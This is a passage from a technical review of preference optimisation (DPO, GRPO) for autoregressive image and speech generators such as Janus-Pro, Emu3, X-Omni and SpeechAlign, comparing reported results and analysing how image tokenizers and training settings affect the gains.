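| Image pairs only | +0.01 | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.97 |
| Both, equal weights | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.15 | −0.46 |
| Both, with PCGrad | +0.02 | −0.15 | +0.13 | −0.48 |
| Both, text weight fixed at 0.93 | +0.03 | −0.13 | +0.16 | −0.65 |
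| Both, weights adjusted during training | +0.01 | +0.15 | +0.18 | −0.71 |

In the larger model, text training raised the text score by 0.26, but adding the image pairs eliminated that gain. Rao and Rachuri recommend balanced weights because these kept the change in the text score slightly positive. However, the balanced runs gained at most 0.04, and a difference below about 0.19 can't be distinguished from chance.

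The imbalance in gradient size does not seem to be the main obstacle to improving text. After balancing, about 70 percent of each step should point in the text direction, ten times as much as before, so most of the text gain should have returned. It did not in the larger model, and in the smaller one the text score was about the same with and without balancing. A later change in the gradients does not explain this either. In the larger model's run with adjusted weights, the cosine between the two tasks stayed near zero for all 1,000 updates, and the text weight settled at about 0.93. Based on the table, the safest way to get better answers from this model is to train on text pairs alone, which had no detectable effect on the larger model's pictures.

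### A large gain from the model's own samples

Tong and colleagues started from 5,600 prompts in T2I-CompBench, which describe scenes with several objects and specify their colours, shapes, textures or positions. Janus-Pro generated four images for each prompt, and an automated scorer rated them. The best and worst became the preferred and rejected images. This is close to the original DPO recipe, except that the scorer replaces human judges.

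They built a separate set of pairs with each of five scorers: HPS, ImageReward, two vision-language models that judge an image against its prompt (UnifiedReward and a fine-tuned verifier), and T2I-CompBench's own evaluation software. They trained a model on each set and tested it on T2I-CompBench and on GenEval, whose short prompts all begin with "a photo of". The table also includes GRPO, the online method they compared with DPO.

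| Scorer used in training | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
| HPS | 53.90 | 50.49 | 77.31 | 79.18 |
| ImageReward | 55.67 | 49.76 | 77.67 | 79.26 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.91 | 48.01 | 80.03 | 80.99 |
| Fine-tuned verifier | 55.10 | 53.11 | – | – |
| T2I-CompBench's own software | 57.81 | 50.01 | 78.86 | 79.44 |

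The highest score comes from training on the test's own criteria, so it probably overstates how much DPO helps. But HPS and ImageReward were built for other purposes, and the models trained with them still gained 15 to 17 points. These gains are far too large to be sampling noise, so they refute the general claim that offline DPO cannot improve images in this model family.

The average hides large differences between categories:

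| T2I-CompBench category | Before | After DPO, range over the five scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 63.3 | 82.9–87.8 |
| Shape | 34.3 | 60.9–65.9 |
| Texture | 48.9 | 76.1–79.2 |
| Spatial relations | 20.2 | 25.3–40.8 |
| Non-spatial relations | 30.5 | 31.2–31.5 |
| Complex prompts | 34.1 | 40.5–41.6 |

Most of the improvement was in giving each object the right attributes. The gain on spatial relations was 5 points with HPS, which rates an image's overall appeal and fit to its prompt, and 20 points with the benchmark's own software, which checks positions. The model evidently learned from the pairs what the scorer could measure.

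DPO hardly changed the overall GenEval score. The benchmark has 553 prompts with four images each. If the images are treated as independent, differences below about 2.3 points between two models could be chance, and all four DPO results fall within that range. DPO did change the images on these prompts too, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled. With ImageReward as the scorer, the share of images with the correct number of objects fell from 54 to 43 percent, while the share with the right colour on each of two objects rose from 64 to 69 percent.

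Janus-Pro can produce better images for GenEval's prompts than these results suggest. When Tong and colleagues sampled four images per prompt and kept the one that a scorer rated highest, the GenEval score was 82.1 with HPS and 84.5 with UnifiedReward, without any training. DPO on T2I-CompBench prompts did not make the model produce such images in a single sample. Since the model could already generate them, the limit seems to be how well training on one kind of prompt transfers to another.

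Tong and colleagues did not report the loss, the KL divergence or the probabilities of the preferred images, so their results show that behaviour changed, but not whether the preferred images became more likely or only the rejected ones became less likely. No human raters judged the images.

The paper also omits the model size and learning rate, which both matter for the comparison with the null result. The project's code repository, *Image-Generation-CoT* (ZiyuGuo99, 2025), does not include them either. Its only DPO script trains a different model, Show-o, and in its latest news entry, dated May 23, 2025, the researchers promised to release the code for this study.

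The model was probably the seven-billion-parameter version, since its starting GenEval score of 78 is close to the 80 that *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) lists for Janus-Pro-7B. The small version probably scores lower, because *UniGen* (2025) reports 78 for its own 1.5-billion-parameter model and presents that model as better than the small Janus-Pro.

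### More pairs, wider contrasts and fresh samples

Tong and colleagues also varied the training data, with HPS as the scorer throughout.

| DPO training | T2I-CompBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 5,600 prompts, best and worst of 4 images | 53.90 | 77.31 |
| Twice as many prompts | 54.12 | 78.88 |
| Three times as many prompts | 54.30 | 79.25 |
| Best and worst of 8 images | 55.17 | about 79.2 |
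| Best and worst of 16 images | 52.85 | 75.30 |
| Three further rounds with new pairs | 55.28 | 77.45 |

Tripling the number of prompts added only 0.4 points on T2I-CompBench, so the first 5,600 pairs already produced nearly all the gain this recipe could give. The extra prompts may have helped more on GenEval, though that gain could be due to chance.

Pairing the best and worst images from a larger sample increases the contrast between them. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst of two images is 1.1 standard deviations. It is 2.1 for four images, 2.8 for eight and 3.5 for sixteen. Eight images gave better results than four, but sixteen gave worse ones. Tong and colleagues attribute the decline to bias from excessive selection, which could arise because the top image of sixteen is more often one whose score is too high. They seem to have trained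 each version once, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

### DPO against GRPO on image tokens

GRPO generates a group of images for each prompt during training, scores them, and rewards each image according to its position in the group. For an image with score r_i, the training signal is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes images with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their values are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. In such a group, GRPO acts only on the best and worst images, the two that DPO would have paired. The main difference is that GRPO draws its images from the current model throughout training, whereas Tong and colleagues generated the DPO pairs once, before training.

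Tong and colleagues gave DPO and GRPO the same prompts, four images per prompt and about the same computing time. With HPS as the scorer, DPO took 2.99 hours on eight A100 processors and GRPO took 2.92. Training took 0.67 hours of DPO's total, and generating and scoring images took the rest. DPO scored 2 to 8 points higher on T2I-CompBench with every scorer. GRPO scored 0.6 to 1.9 points higher on GenEval with all four scorers tested, although no single difference exceeds sampling error. The researchers conclude that DPO is stronger on prompts like those in training and that GRPO generalises better.

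That ranking may not hold in other settings. The two methods had equal computing time but may not have been tuned equally well, and without the learning rates we can't tell whether either could have improved further. A later variant of GRPO did go further on GenEval. It limits updates in irrelevant parts of the image and discourages sudden drops in entropy, and it raised Janus-Pro's score from 78 to 89. Online training can therefore change these image tokens substantially, as can DPO with fixed pairs. Rao and Rachuri's advice to turn to online methods or continuous representations may be sound for other reasons, but discrete tokens do not make it necessary.

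### An earlier gain on Show-o

In January, *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that DPO worked on Show-o, another model that generates images as discrete tokens. Show-o fills in an image's tokens over 18 steps, several at a time, instead of strictly one after another, so this result is not direct evidence about Janus-Pro. It does show that vector quantization by itself need not prevent DPO from working.

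Guo and colleagues wrote 13,000 prompts from GenEval's templates and removed those that overlapped with the test. Show-o generated about 50 images per prompt, each labeled as matching the prompt or not. Pairing matching images with non-matching ones gave about 10,000 pairs. Training took one pass in batches of ten, or about 1,000 updates, at a learning rate of 0.00001. The researchers then sampled new images from the trained model and repeated the process with 7,000 fresh pairs.

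| GenEval category | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 52 | 70 | 72 |
| Counting | 49 | 50 | 53 |
| Colours | 82 | 82 | 84 |
| Position | 11 | 30 | 40 |
| Attributes of two objects | 28 | 43 | 46 |
| Overall | 53 | 62 | 65 |

The training prompts had the same form as the test prompts, as in the T2I-CompBench experiment. Without DPO, generating 20 images per prompt and selecting one with a fine-tuned verifier raised the model's score to 63. After two rounds of DPO, the model scored slightly higher with a single image per prompt.

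### Which differences could explain the gap

The null result and the two gains come from training runs that differ in almost every setting:

| | Janus-Pro, null result | Janus-Pro, large gain | Show-o, gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 and 7 billion | probably 7 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Image pairs | 150–288 | about 5,600 | about 10,000 |
| Preferred image | photograph, or better of two samples | best of four samples | sample that matches the prompt |
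| Rejected image | generated image | worst of four samples | sample that does not match |
| Pairs processed in training | 1,000 | at least 5,600 for a full pass | about 10,000 |
| Pairs per update | 1 | not stated | 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | not stated | 0.00001 |
| Main test | CLIPScore | T2I-CompBench | GenEval |

Too little training is the strongest candidate explanation for the null result. The loss in that run stayed at its starting value, as it would if the updates were too few or too small. The Show-o run made the same number of updates, but each one averaged ten pairs and used a learning rate ten times higher. Averaging matters when gradients from different pairs have little in common, because it cancels some of what is specific to each pair. The main evidence against this explanation is the text run, where the null run's learning rate and number of updates were enough. For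 it to hold, images would have to need larger or less noisy updates than text, and the size of their gradients doesn't suggest that they do.

The number of pairs may also matter, mainly for whether learning carries over to new prompts. Rao and Rachuri got the same result with 150 and 288 pairs, but they acknowledge this range is narrow. The other study used at least 5,600. Nobody has tested Janus-Pro between 288 and 5,600 pairs, where any benefit from extra data would have to appear.

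The photographs are unlikely to be the only cause of the null result. They are off-policy for the model, but replacing them with Janus-Pro's own samples did not change the outcome. However, those 153 pairs still had less contrast than pairs made from the best and worst of four samples, and CLIP was the only judge. The prompts could also contribute. T2I-CompBench repeats a few kinds of requirement, such as the right colour on the right object, so its pairs may train the model on the same skills many times. COCO captions describe varied everyday scenes, and improving the match to one caption may have little in common with improving the match to another. Measuring gradient cosines for the T2I-CompBench pairs would test this.

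The choice of test can explain some of the difference in reported improvement, because CLIPScore changes little even when other measures rise sharply, but it cannot explain a KL divergence of 0.041 nats. The use of adapters is another untested difference, and Rao and Rachuri note that training the full network might change the result.

Repeating the null experiment on the same 288 pairs at ten times the learning rate would show whether the loss can fall. Training on 288 pairs chosen at random from the 5,600, with the settings that worked for the full set, would show how much of the gain depends on the amount of data.

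## Emu3 and the image tokenizer: what a picture's tokens carry

Emu3, an eight-billion-parameter model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, generates text, images and video by predicting one token at a time. Its developers, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, applied DPO to its image generation (*Emu3*, 2024). People rated the results higher, while most automated scores fell. The developers also saved the exact tokens of every sampled image, a precaution text models rarely need, because decoding an image and tokenizing it again can change many of them. How much a change in token probabilities alters a picture therefore depends on the tokenizer as well as the training.

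### Training on human choices

Emu3's tokenizer shrinks each side of a picture by a factor of eight and uses a codebook of 32,768 entries. A 512 × 512 pixel picture becomes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens, about seven times as many as in Janus-Pro. At 15 bits each, the tokens take up 7.7 kilobytes, about one percent of the uncompressed picture's size.

Before DPO, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on images with high automated preference scores and raised the resolution to 720 pixels. A square picture of that size has 8,100 tokens. They then built the preference pairs in three steps:

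1. The fine-tuned model generated 8 to 10 images for each prompt collected from users.
2. Three voters rated each prompt's images for visual appeal and agreement with the prompt.
3. The image with the highest score became the preferred one, and the image with the lowest score became the rejected one.

These are on-policy pairs with human labels, as in the original DPO recipe. The training objective combined the DPO loss with the cross-entropy loss for next-token prediction, much like the added likelihood term in mathematical training. If the cross-entropy term covered the preferred images, that term alone would have taught the model to imitate the best of eight to ten samples. Wang and colleagues did not report a run with only one of the two terms, so the Emu3-DPO results show the combined effect but not how much the comparison with rejected images adds.

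### Better ratings and lower scores

To compare models, Wang and colleagues collected 100 prompts and asked three people to judge each image for visual quality and agreement with the prompt. They report that DPO improved both, and they show the gain in a chart without stating a win rate in the text. The automated scores mostly went the other way:

| Measure | Emu3 | Emu3-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| FID on COCO captions (lower is better) | 12.8 | 19.3 |
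| CLIP similarity to the prompt | 0.313 | 0.312 |
| GenEval, original prompts | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| GenEval, expanded prompts | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| T2I-CompBench colour, original prompts | 0.611 | 0.551 |
| T2I-CompBench colour, expanded prompts | 0.791 | 0.754 |
| T2I-CompBench texture, original prompts | 0.618 | 0.548 |
| DPG-Bench | 80.6 | 81.6 |

The largest change is in the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real photographs as two populations. An image-recognition network turns every image into a list of features. With μ for the average features, Σ for their covariances, and the subscripts r and g for real and generated images, the distance is

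$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

For a single feature, this reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the photographs have a standard deviation of 1 and the generated images have the same mean but half the standard deviation, the distance is 0.25, however attractive each image is. FID therefore rises when a model's images become more polished and less like everyday photographs, and also when they become more like each other, and training on human preferences could easily cause both changes.

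The drop of 0.02 on GenEval is small enough to be chance, but the drops of six and seven points on T2I-CompBench are probably real. Wang and colleagues suggest that their voters favoured overall beauty, which the automated measures do not test. This fits the losses on colour and texture, but not the raters' view that the images also followed their prompts better. The raters may have judged attractive images more leniently, or the users' prompts may have covered different things than the benchmark prompts.

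Prompt wording affects these scores more than DPO does. Emu3 learned from long synthetic captions, and its GenEval score rose by 0.12 when GPT-4V expanded the benchmark's short prompts. DPG-Bench, the only benchmark in the table on which Emu3-DPO improved, already uses long prompts.

The table also does not isolate the effect of DPO, because Emu3 produced 512-pixel images for these tests and Emu3-DPO produced 720-pixel images. This difference in resolution can change the features used to compute FID. The lower resolution also suggests that the first column may describe the model before fine-tuning, whereas DPO started from the fine-tuned model. Scoring the fine-tuned model at 720 pixels would show how much of the change came from DPO.

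These results differ from the Janus-Pro null result, in which the loss, the KL divergence and the image scores all stayed nearly flat. Conflicting scores usually mean that the model has changed and that its new images are better by some measures and worse by others. Without a KL divergence between the two versions of Emu3, however, we can't tell how much preference training changed the model. *Emu3.5* (2025) reports that the successor model was post-trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

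### How a codebook takes shape

Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, explain that training typically adjusts an image tokenizer's encoder E, codebook and decoder D together, mainly so that the output resembles the input. With ẑ for the codebook entries that replace the encoder's vectors E(x), the classic loss for a picture x is

$$L=\lVert x-D(\hat z)\rVert^2+\lVert \mathrm{sg}[E(x)]-\hat z\rVert^2+\kappa\,\lVert E(x)-\mathrm{sg}[\hat z]\rVert^2$$

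Here sg marks a quantity that training treats as fixed, and κ is a constant. The first term measures the error in the reconstructed picture. The second moves codebook entries toward the encoder's vectors, and the third, the commitment loss, keeps those vectors close to the entries. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so training passes the decoder's gradient directly to the encoder. For Emu3, Wang and colleagues also used a perceptual loss, which compares images by the features of a recognition network, and an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to tell reconstructions from originals.

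This objective tests the path from a picture to tokens and back to a picture. It does not test whether decoding tokens into a picture and encoding that picture again returns the same tokens. It also does not require two different token sequences to produce visibly different pictures.

### Re-encoding an image changes its tokens

Jovanović and colleagues wanted to hide a watermark in the choice of tokens, so they measured how many tokens stayed the same when an image was decoded and tokenized again. For 1,000 images generated with Taming, an early autoregressive image model, the average was only 66 percent. For 1,000 texts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 99.5 percent.

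The match fell to 31 percent after strong JPEG compression, 26 percent after blurring and 11 percent after doubling the brightness. Rotating the image by ten degrees left 2 percent of the tokens unchanged, and mirroring it left 1 percent. Each token describes roughly one patch of the picture, so a small shift of the contents changes nearly all the tokens.

The researchers give two reasons for the mismatch. Tokenizers never encounter decoded samples during training, and such samples often differ from natural images. The encoder is also sensitive to small spatial changes that leave the meaning of a picture intact. Their remedy fine-tunes the decoder and a copy of the encoder E′ to recover the original codebook entries, by minimising

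$$\lVert \hat z-E'(a(D(\hat z)))\rVert^2$$

where a is a random alteration such as JPEG compression. The codebook and the original encoder stay unchanged, so the image model does not need retraining.

The loss of tokens can be far greater than the loss of information. *BitMark* (2025) examined Infinity, a model with a very large codebook in which each token consists of 32 or more bits. After re-encoding, only 2.4 percent of the tokens were the same, because a single wrong bit changes the whole token. But 77 percent of the bits were the same, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

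### What re-encoding does to the log-ratio

Suppose Wang and colleagues had saved their samples as ordinary picture files. DPO would then have computed each log-ratio from the re-encoded tokens s′ instead of the sampled tokens s:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s'\mid x)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s'_t\mid x,s'_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s'_t\mid x,s'_{<t})}$$

The log-ratio would still start at zero, but the updates would favour tokens the model had not generated. A replaced token would also change the context for every later position, including those where the token was unchanged.

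As a rough estimate, if the preferred image supplies half of a margin of 22.5 nats, its re-encoded tokens gain 11.25 nats. Suppose this gain is spread evenly over all positions, and the sequence the model originally sampled gains only where its tokens match the re-encoded ones. With 66 percent of tokens matching, the original sequence gains about 7.4 nats. After JPEG compression, with 31 percent matching, it gains about 3.5 nats.

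The changed contexts would lower these estimates. But if the replacement token's output vector is similar to the original's, raising the probability of one token also tends to raise the other's. Jovanović and colleagues tested neither Emu3 nor DPO, so the match for Emu3's tokenizer may differ from the one used here.

Storing the sampled tokens also keeps the labels accurate, because the voters judged the picture those tokens produced. Re-encoding that picture gives tokens that decode to a slightly different picture, which nobody has rated.

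Photographs have no sampled tokens, so they have to pass through the encoder. The model learned from encoded images in pretraining, so the resulting tokens need not be unusual for it, but their distribution differs somewhat from that of sampled tokens, partly because errors accumulate during generation. When the preferred image is an encoded photograph and the rejected one is sampled, DPO can therefore widen the margin by favouring whatever is typical of encoded images, without learning what makes a picture better. Re-encoding the rejected image would remove part of this difference but introduce the token errors described above. This shortcut should make the loss fall more easily, so it does not explain why the loss stayed flat when Rao and Rachuri trained Janus-Pro on photographs.

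### Many sequences for one picture

When re-encoding an image changes a token, the new token is usually similar to the original. *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models* (2025) groups similar codebook entries into clusters and notes that a changed token usually stays in the same cluster, so a watermark that depends on the cluster rather than the exact token can survive. This similarity between tokens, together with a tokenizer's ability to reconstruct pictures well, suggests that many different sequences decode to nearly the same image.

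The number of such sequences can be huge. Suppose each of Emu3's 4,096 tokens had one near-duplicate that produced the same visible result. There would then be 2^4096 sequences for a single picture. If the model gave them all the same probability, the log-probability of any one sequence would be

$$4096\times\ln 2\approx 2{,}839\ \text{nats}$$

below that of the picture as a whole. DPO uses the probability of one sequence, while the viewer cares about the sum over all the sequences that look alike.

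During training, a preferred sequence can lose probability while its picture becomes more likely, if other sequences that decode to the same picture gain probability. Similarly, a gain in chat can be spread across several good replies. DPO can also increase the margin without visibly improving the image. If the preferred image has one token at a position and the rejected image has its near-duplicate, DPO pushes the two tokens' probabilities apart even though the decoder renders them alike. With 2,000 such positions, an average contribution of about 0.011 nats from each would bring the margin to 22.5 nats.

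No experiment with DPO has isolated either effect. Redundancy cannot be a general barrier, since Tong and colleagues obtained large gains on Janus-Pro, but it is a reason to judge image models by their samples and not by the margin alone.

### Which tokens matter for the reward

An image token's entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the codebook entries at that position. For a codebook of 16,384 entries, the maximum is ln 16,384, or about 9.7 nats.

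In text, high-entropy tokens such as "however" often mark a turn in the reasoning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Critical-token Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Image Generation*, found no such simple rule for images. High entropy occurred mainly in the background for one prompt and in the main subject for another. Sharp changes in entropy between neighbouring positions were more consistent, and tended to follow the outlines of objects.

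A token's effect also depends on its position. When the researchers disturbed the first 58 tokens of an image, its overall layout changed. Disturbing 58 tokens from the middle changed only local details, because the earlier tokens had already fixed the composition.

Their training method, a variant of GRPO, updates the model on three groups of tokens, each 10 percent of the image: the earliest tokens, those where entropy changes most sharply, and those that differ most between images for the same prompt. The table shows results for the one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, with GenEval's own scoring as the reward.

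| Tokens used in training | GenEval | T2I-CompBench colour | T2I-CompBench texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.73 | 0.344 | 0.279 |
| All | 0.84 | 0.705 | 0.462 |
| Earliest 10% | 0.82 | 0.608 | 0.350 |
| Sharpest entropy changes, 10% | 0.81 | 0.544 | 0.337 |
| Most varied, 10% | 0.82 | 0.672 | 0.410 |
| All three groups | 0.83 | 0.660 | 0.399 |
| All three groups, with extra weighting | 0.85 | 0.737 | 0.480 |

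On GenEval, training on any one of the groups gave most of the gain from training on the whole image. Training on the selected 30 percent of the tokens did better than training on the other 70 percent. On T2I-CompBench, whose prompts differ from those in training, the three groups without extra weighting scored four to six points below GRPO on all tokens, so the remaining tokens helped somewhat with new kinds of prompt.

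The extra weight closes this gap. For position t, it is the running average of the per-token log-ratios, each limited to a small range ±ε:

$$w_t=\frac1t\sum_{j=1}^{t}\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})},\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\right)$$

DPO sums these same log-ratios. The weight as defined is zero before the first update, so the code presumably adds a constant. Zhang and colleagues also found that the log-probabilities of the earliest tokens moved less during training than those of tokens along the structure of objects. So the change is uneven across an image, at least in GRPO.

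*From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis* (2026) selects tokens directly by their entropy. It excludes each image's low-entropy tokens from the reward-driven update and gives the high-entropy ones a bonus. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' maps, this rule would emphasise the background in some images and the subject in others.

### Tokens that describe content instead of pixels

Emu3 and Janus-Pro generate images with reconstruction tokenizers, which are trained to reproduce the picture. A semantic tokenizer instead keeps the information needed to understand it. *X-Omni* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds one from SigLIP 2, a vision encoder, by adding a codebook of 16,384 entries and training the tokenizer together with a small language model on visual understanding tasks. These tokens leave out much of the fine detail, so a diffusion model based on FLUX.1-dev turns them into the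 finished picture.

Geng and colleagues then used 200 steps of GRPO to train the seven-billion-parameter language model that predicts the tokens. The reward combined aesthetic quality, agreement with the prompt and the accuracy of any text in the image. The average reward soon exceeded the reward of the best of several samples from the model before GRPO. They attribute part of the gain to GRPO removing a mismatch. The diffusion decoder had learned from encoded images, but in use it receives tokens from the language model. X-Omni scored 87.7 on DPG-Bench, compared with 84.2 for Janus-Pro and 80.6 for Emu3.

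X-Omni's training used a learning rate of 0.000001, the same as in the Janus-Pro run by Rao and Rachuri that left the larger model almost unchanged. That rate is therefore not always too low for image tokens, although X-Omni used a batch of 512 at each step, whereas Rao and Rachuri used a single pair, trained small adapters and used a different loss.

Semantic tokens may plausibly respond better to rewards, but X-Omni's scores do not show this, because the models being compared also differ in their data, decoders and rewards. If a token mostly describes content, changing its probability should affect what the picture shows, and less of the preference margin should come from differences in texture that people can't see. But a diffusion decoder starts from random noise, so one token sequence can produce several pictures. Some preferences between two images would reflect that noise, which training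 the token model cannot change. A fair test would train two token models on the same images, one with each kind of tokenizer, and then fine-tune both on the same preference pairs.

*Selftok* (2025), from Huawei, describes a third design. Its tokens form a sequence derived from the steps of a diffusion process, so each token builds on the earlier ones, as words do in a sentence. The tokens do not correspond to patches of the image.

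Geng and colleagues also found that X-Omni works well without classifier-free guidance, while Emu3 and Janus-Pro produce much worse images without it. Guidance computes the logits twice, with the prompt (ℓ_c) and without it (ℓ_u), and exaggerates the difference:

$$\ell=\ell_u+s\,(\ell_c-\ell_u)$$

Wang and colleagues used a guidance scale of s = 5 in several of their tests of Emu3. At this scale, if DPO raises a token's logit by 0.01 with the prompt and leaves it unchanged without the prompt, the guided logit rises by 0.05. If both logits rise by 0.01, the guided logit rises by only 0.01. Guidance can therefore enlarge the small shifts that DPO makes at each position, provided they depend on the prompt. Guided samples also come from a different distribution than the one whose probabilities enter the DPO loss.

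### Pairs without a clear winner

A preference pair can have the right tokens and still give the model nothing useful to learn. *OSPO* (Oh, Kim et al., 2025) examined 16,000 pairs, each made up of the best and worst of several images that Janus-Pro-7B had generated and scored itself. Every category of prompt included pairs whose two images followed the prompt equally well. If the prompt asks for a red cup on a blue table and both images show exactly that, or both get everything wrong, one of them still becomes the preferred image because the recipe always picks a best and a worst.

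Such pairs are harmful if the goal is to follow prompts, but they can still be useful. Emu3's voters also judged visual appeal, and one of two correct images can be clearly more attractive. Whether a pair is ambiguous depends on what the label is meant to measure.

OSPO creates the contrast between preferred and rejected images through the prompt instead of relying on chance differences between samples. The model writes altered versions of a prompt by replacing, swapping or dropping an object or attribute. It then adds the same background detail to the original and altered prompts and generates one image for each. The image for the original prompt is preferred.

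To filter the pairs, the model splits the original prompt into yes-or-no questions and answers them for both images. An answer's score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". OSPO drops a pair if the preferred image's average score is below 0.6, equivalent to an average "yes" probability of 80 percent if the two probabilities sum to one. It also drops the pair if the rejected image passes every question. Since the same model generates and judges the images, the filter can miss errors that the model doesn't recognize.

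Training used 20,000 of the remaining examples. The loss is a version of SimPO that gives double weight to tokens belonging to the named objects, with a likelihood term on the preferred image to support its overall structure. OSPO outperformed other self-training methods on T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench, with the largest gains on attributes such as colour. Because OSPO changes the pairs, the weights and the loss together, this result does not show how much the cleaner pairs contributed.

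### Summing or averaging over tokens

In *VCE*, Han, Gong and colleagues (2025) used preference training to stop LlamaGen, another model that generates images from VQ tokens, from imitating particular artists, drawing certain objects or producing nudity. As in OSPO, the preferred and rejected images came from different prompts. LlamaGen first generated the rejected images, which contained the unwanted content. A vision-language model then described each one without that content, and LlamaGen generated the preferred image from the new description.

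Han and colleagues report that training collapsed with the standard DPO loss. They attribute this to summing over image tokens, which they think increases the variance of the gradient. They instead divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens, and they drop random words from the prompt during training. The score in the table, where higher is better, is the CLIP similarity between other artists' prompts and their images, minus the similarity between the target artist's images and the unwanted style.

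| Training | Removing Rembrandt | Removing Andy Warhol |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, safe images only | 5.40 | 1.19 |
| DPO | 5.94 | 2.80 |
| DPO with dropped words | 6.40 | 2.84 |
| DPO with dropped words and averaging | 6.60 | 5.18 |

Plain DPO beat supervised training for both artists, so at least some versions of the model were still useful despite its collapse. Averaging helped a lot with Warhol but only slightly with Rembrandt.

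The variance explanation is incomplete. If both images have n tokens, averaging gives exactly the DPO loss with β/n in place of β, which scales the signal and the noise in the gradient by the same factor. With β = 0.1 and 1,000 tokens, the effective β is 0.0001. At a margin of 22.5 nats, the loss is still 0.692, compared with 0.1 for ordinary DPO, so the loss curve looks much smoother for the same change in the model. The pair's weight in the gradient also stays close to one half, so training keeps widening the margin long after ordinary DPO's gradient would have shrunk. Averaging may still work better with a given optimiser and learning rate, but a fair comparison would first try ordinary DPO with a smaller β and other learning rates.

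The full method changed the images substantially. On a set of risky prompts, a detector found 46 exposed body parts, down from 269. After the model was trained to remove cars, a classifier recognised a car in 4.7 percent of the images that should have shown one, and the correct object in 97.5 percent of the images of other objects. After training to remove horses, the figures were 11.1 percent for horses but only 62.0 percent for other objects.

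## Speech: preference training with discrete and with continuous tokens

Janus-Pro and Emu3 generate a picture piece by piece and pick each piece from a codebook, while Stable Diffusion does neither. Comparing the three therefore can't show whether either difference makes DPO harder. Speech models allow the two differences to be examined separately, because some text-to-speech systems generate discrete tokens in sequence and others generate continuous vectors in sequence. DPO has improved both kinds of system, but it can also make either kind worse.

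### How a recording becomes tokens

The encoder of an audio codec turns a recording into a series of vectors, often 50 per second. Many codecs then apply residual vector quantization. They approximate each vector with the nearest entry in a first codebook, approximate the remaining error with an entry from a second, and refine the result with further codebooks. A codec with eight codebooks and 50 vectors per second produces 400 tokens per second. Ten seconds of speech take 4,000 tokens, about as many as a 512 × 512 image in Emu3.

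In some systems, an autoregressive model generates the tokens of the first codebook, which carry most of the spoken content, and a second model generates the tokens of the remaining codebooks.

Researchers usually report two automated measures, word error rate (WER) and speaker similarity. WER is the number of errors in a speech recogniser's transcript of the output, divided by the number of words in the text to be spoken. Speaker similarity is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the generated voice and a sample of the target voice.

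### Gains on discrete codec tokens

*SpeechAlign* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied DPO to the first-codebook tokens of a model based on SpeechGPT. For each of 50,000 transcribed recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, the preferred output was the recording's own tokens and the rejected output was the tokens the model generated for the same transcript. In a check of 100 pairs, people preferred the speech rebuilt from the real tokens in 71 percent of pairs and the model's version in 8 percent. After each round of DPO, the improved model generated new rejected outputs.

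| Training | WER | Speaker similarity | Listeners, quality (1 to 5) | Listeners, voice match (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.2% | 0.87 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| More supervised training on the real tokens | 8.0% | 0.88 | 3.07 | 3.13 |
| DPO, one round | 6.7% | 0.88 | 3.20 | 3.33 |
| DPO, two rounds | 6.2% | 0.89 | 3.67 | 3.40 |
| DPO, three rounds | 6.0% | 0.90 | 3.73 | 3.93 |

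Supervised training on the same recordings did not help, so the gain came from the contrast with the rejected outputs. The gain was also close to its limit, because the second model's speech had a WER of 5.9 percent even when it received the tokens of real recordings. A fourth round made the results worse, and training on 250,000 pairs helped no more than training on 50,000. The listener scores rest on only six ratings per evaluation, so small differences between them mean little.

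*Preference Alignment Improves Language Model-Based TTS* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied DPO to a model with 1.15 billion parameters that generates all eight codebooks. The model generated ten spoken versions of each text in LibriSpeech's 960-hour training set. Automated scorers ranked the versions by WER, speaker similarity and predicted listener rating, and the preference pairs came from the top and bottom fifths. DPO lowered the average WER from 4.5 to 3.0 percent, and raised similarity from 0.635 to 0.667 and the predicted rating from 3.80 to 4.23. Real recordings scored 0.625 for similarity and 4.08 for predicted rating. Some of the model's lead over real recordings may reflect the scorers' biases, since the same scorers had selected the pairs.

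Tian and colleagues made about 350 updates at a learning rate of 0.0000003, fewer and smaller than the 1,000 updates that left Janus-Pro's images almost unchanged. Small updates can therefore change the output of a model that generates discrete tokens. As with X-Omni, one clear difference from the Janus-Pro experiment is the batch size, which Tian and colleagues deliberately kept large.

### Real recordings as the preferred output

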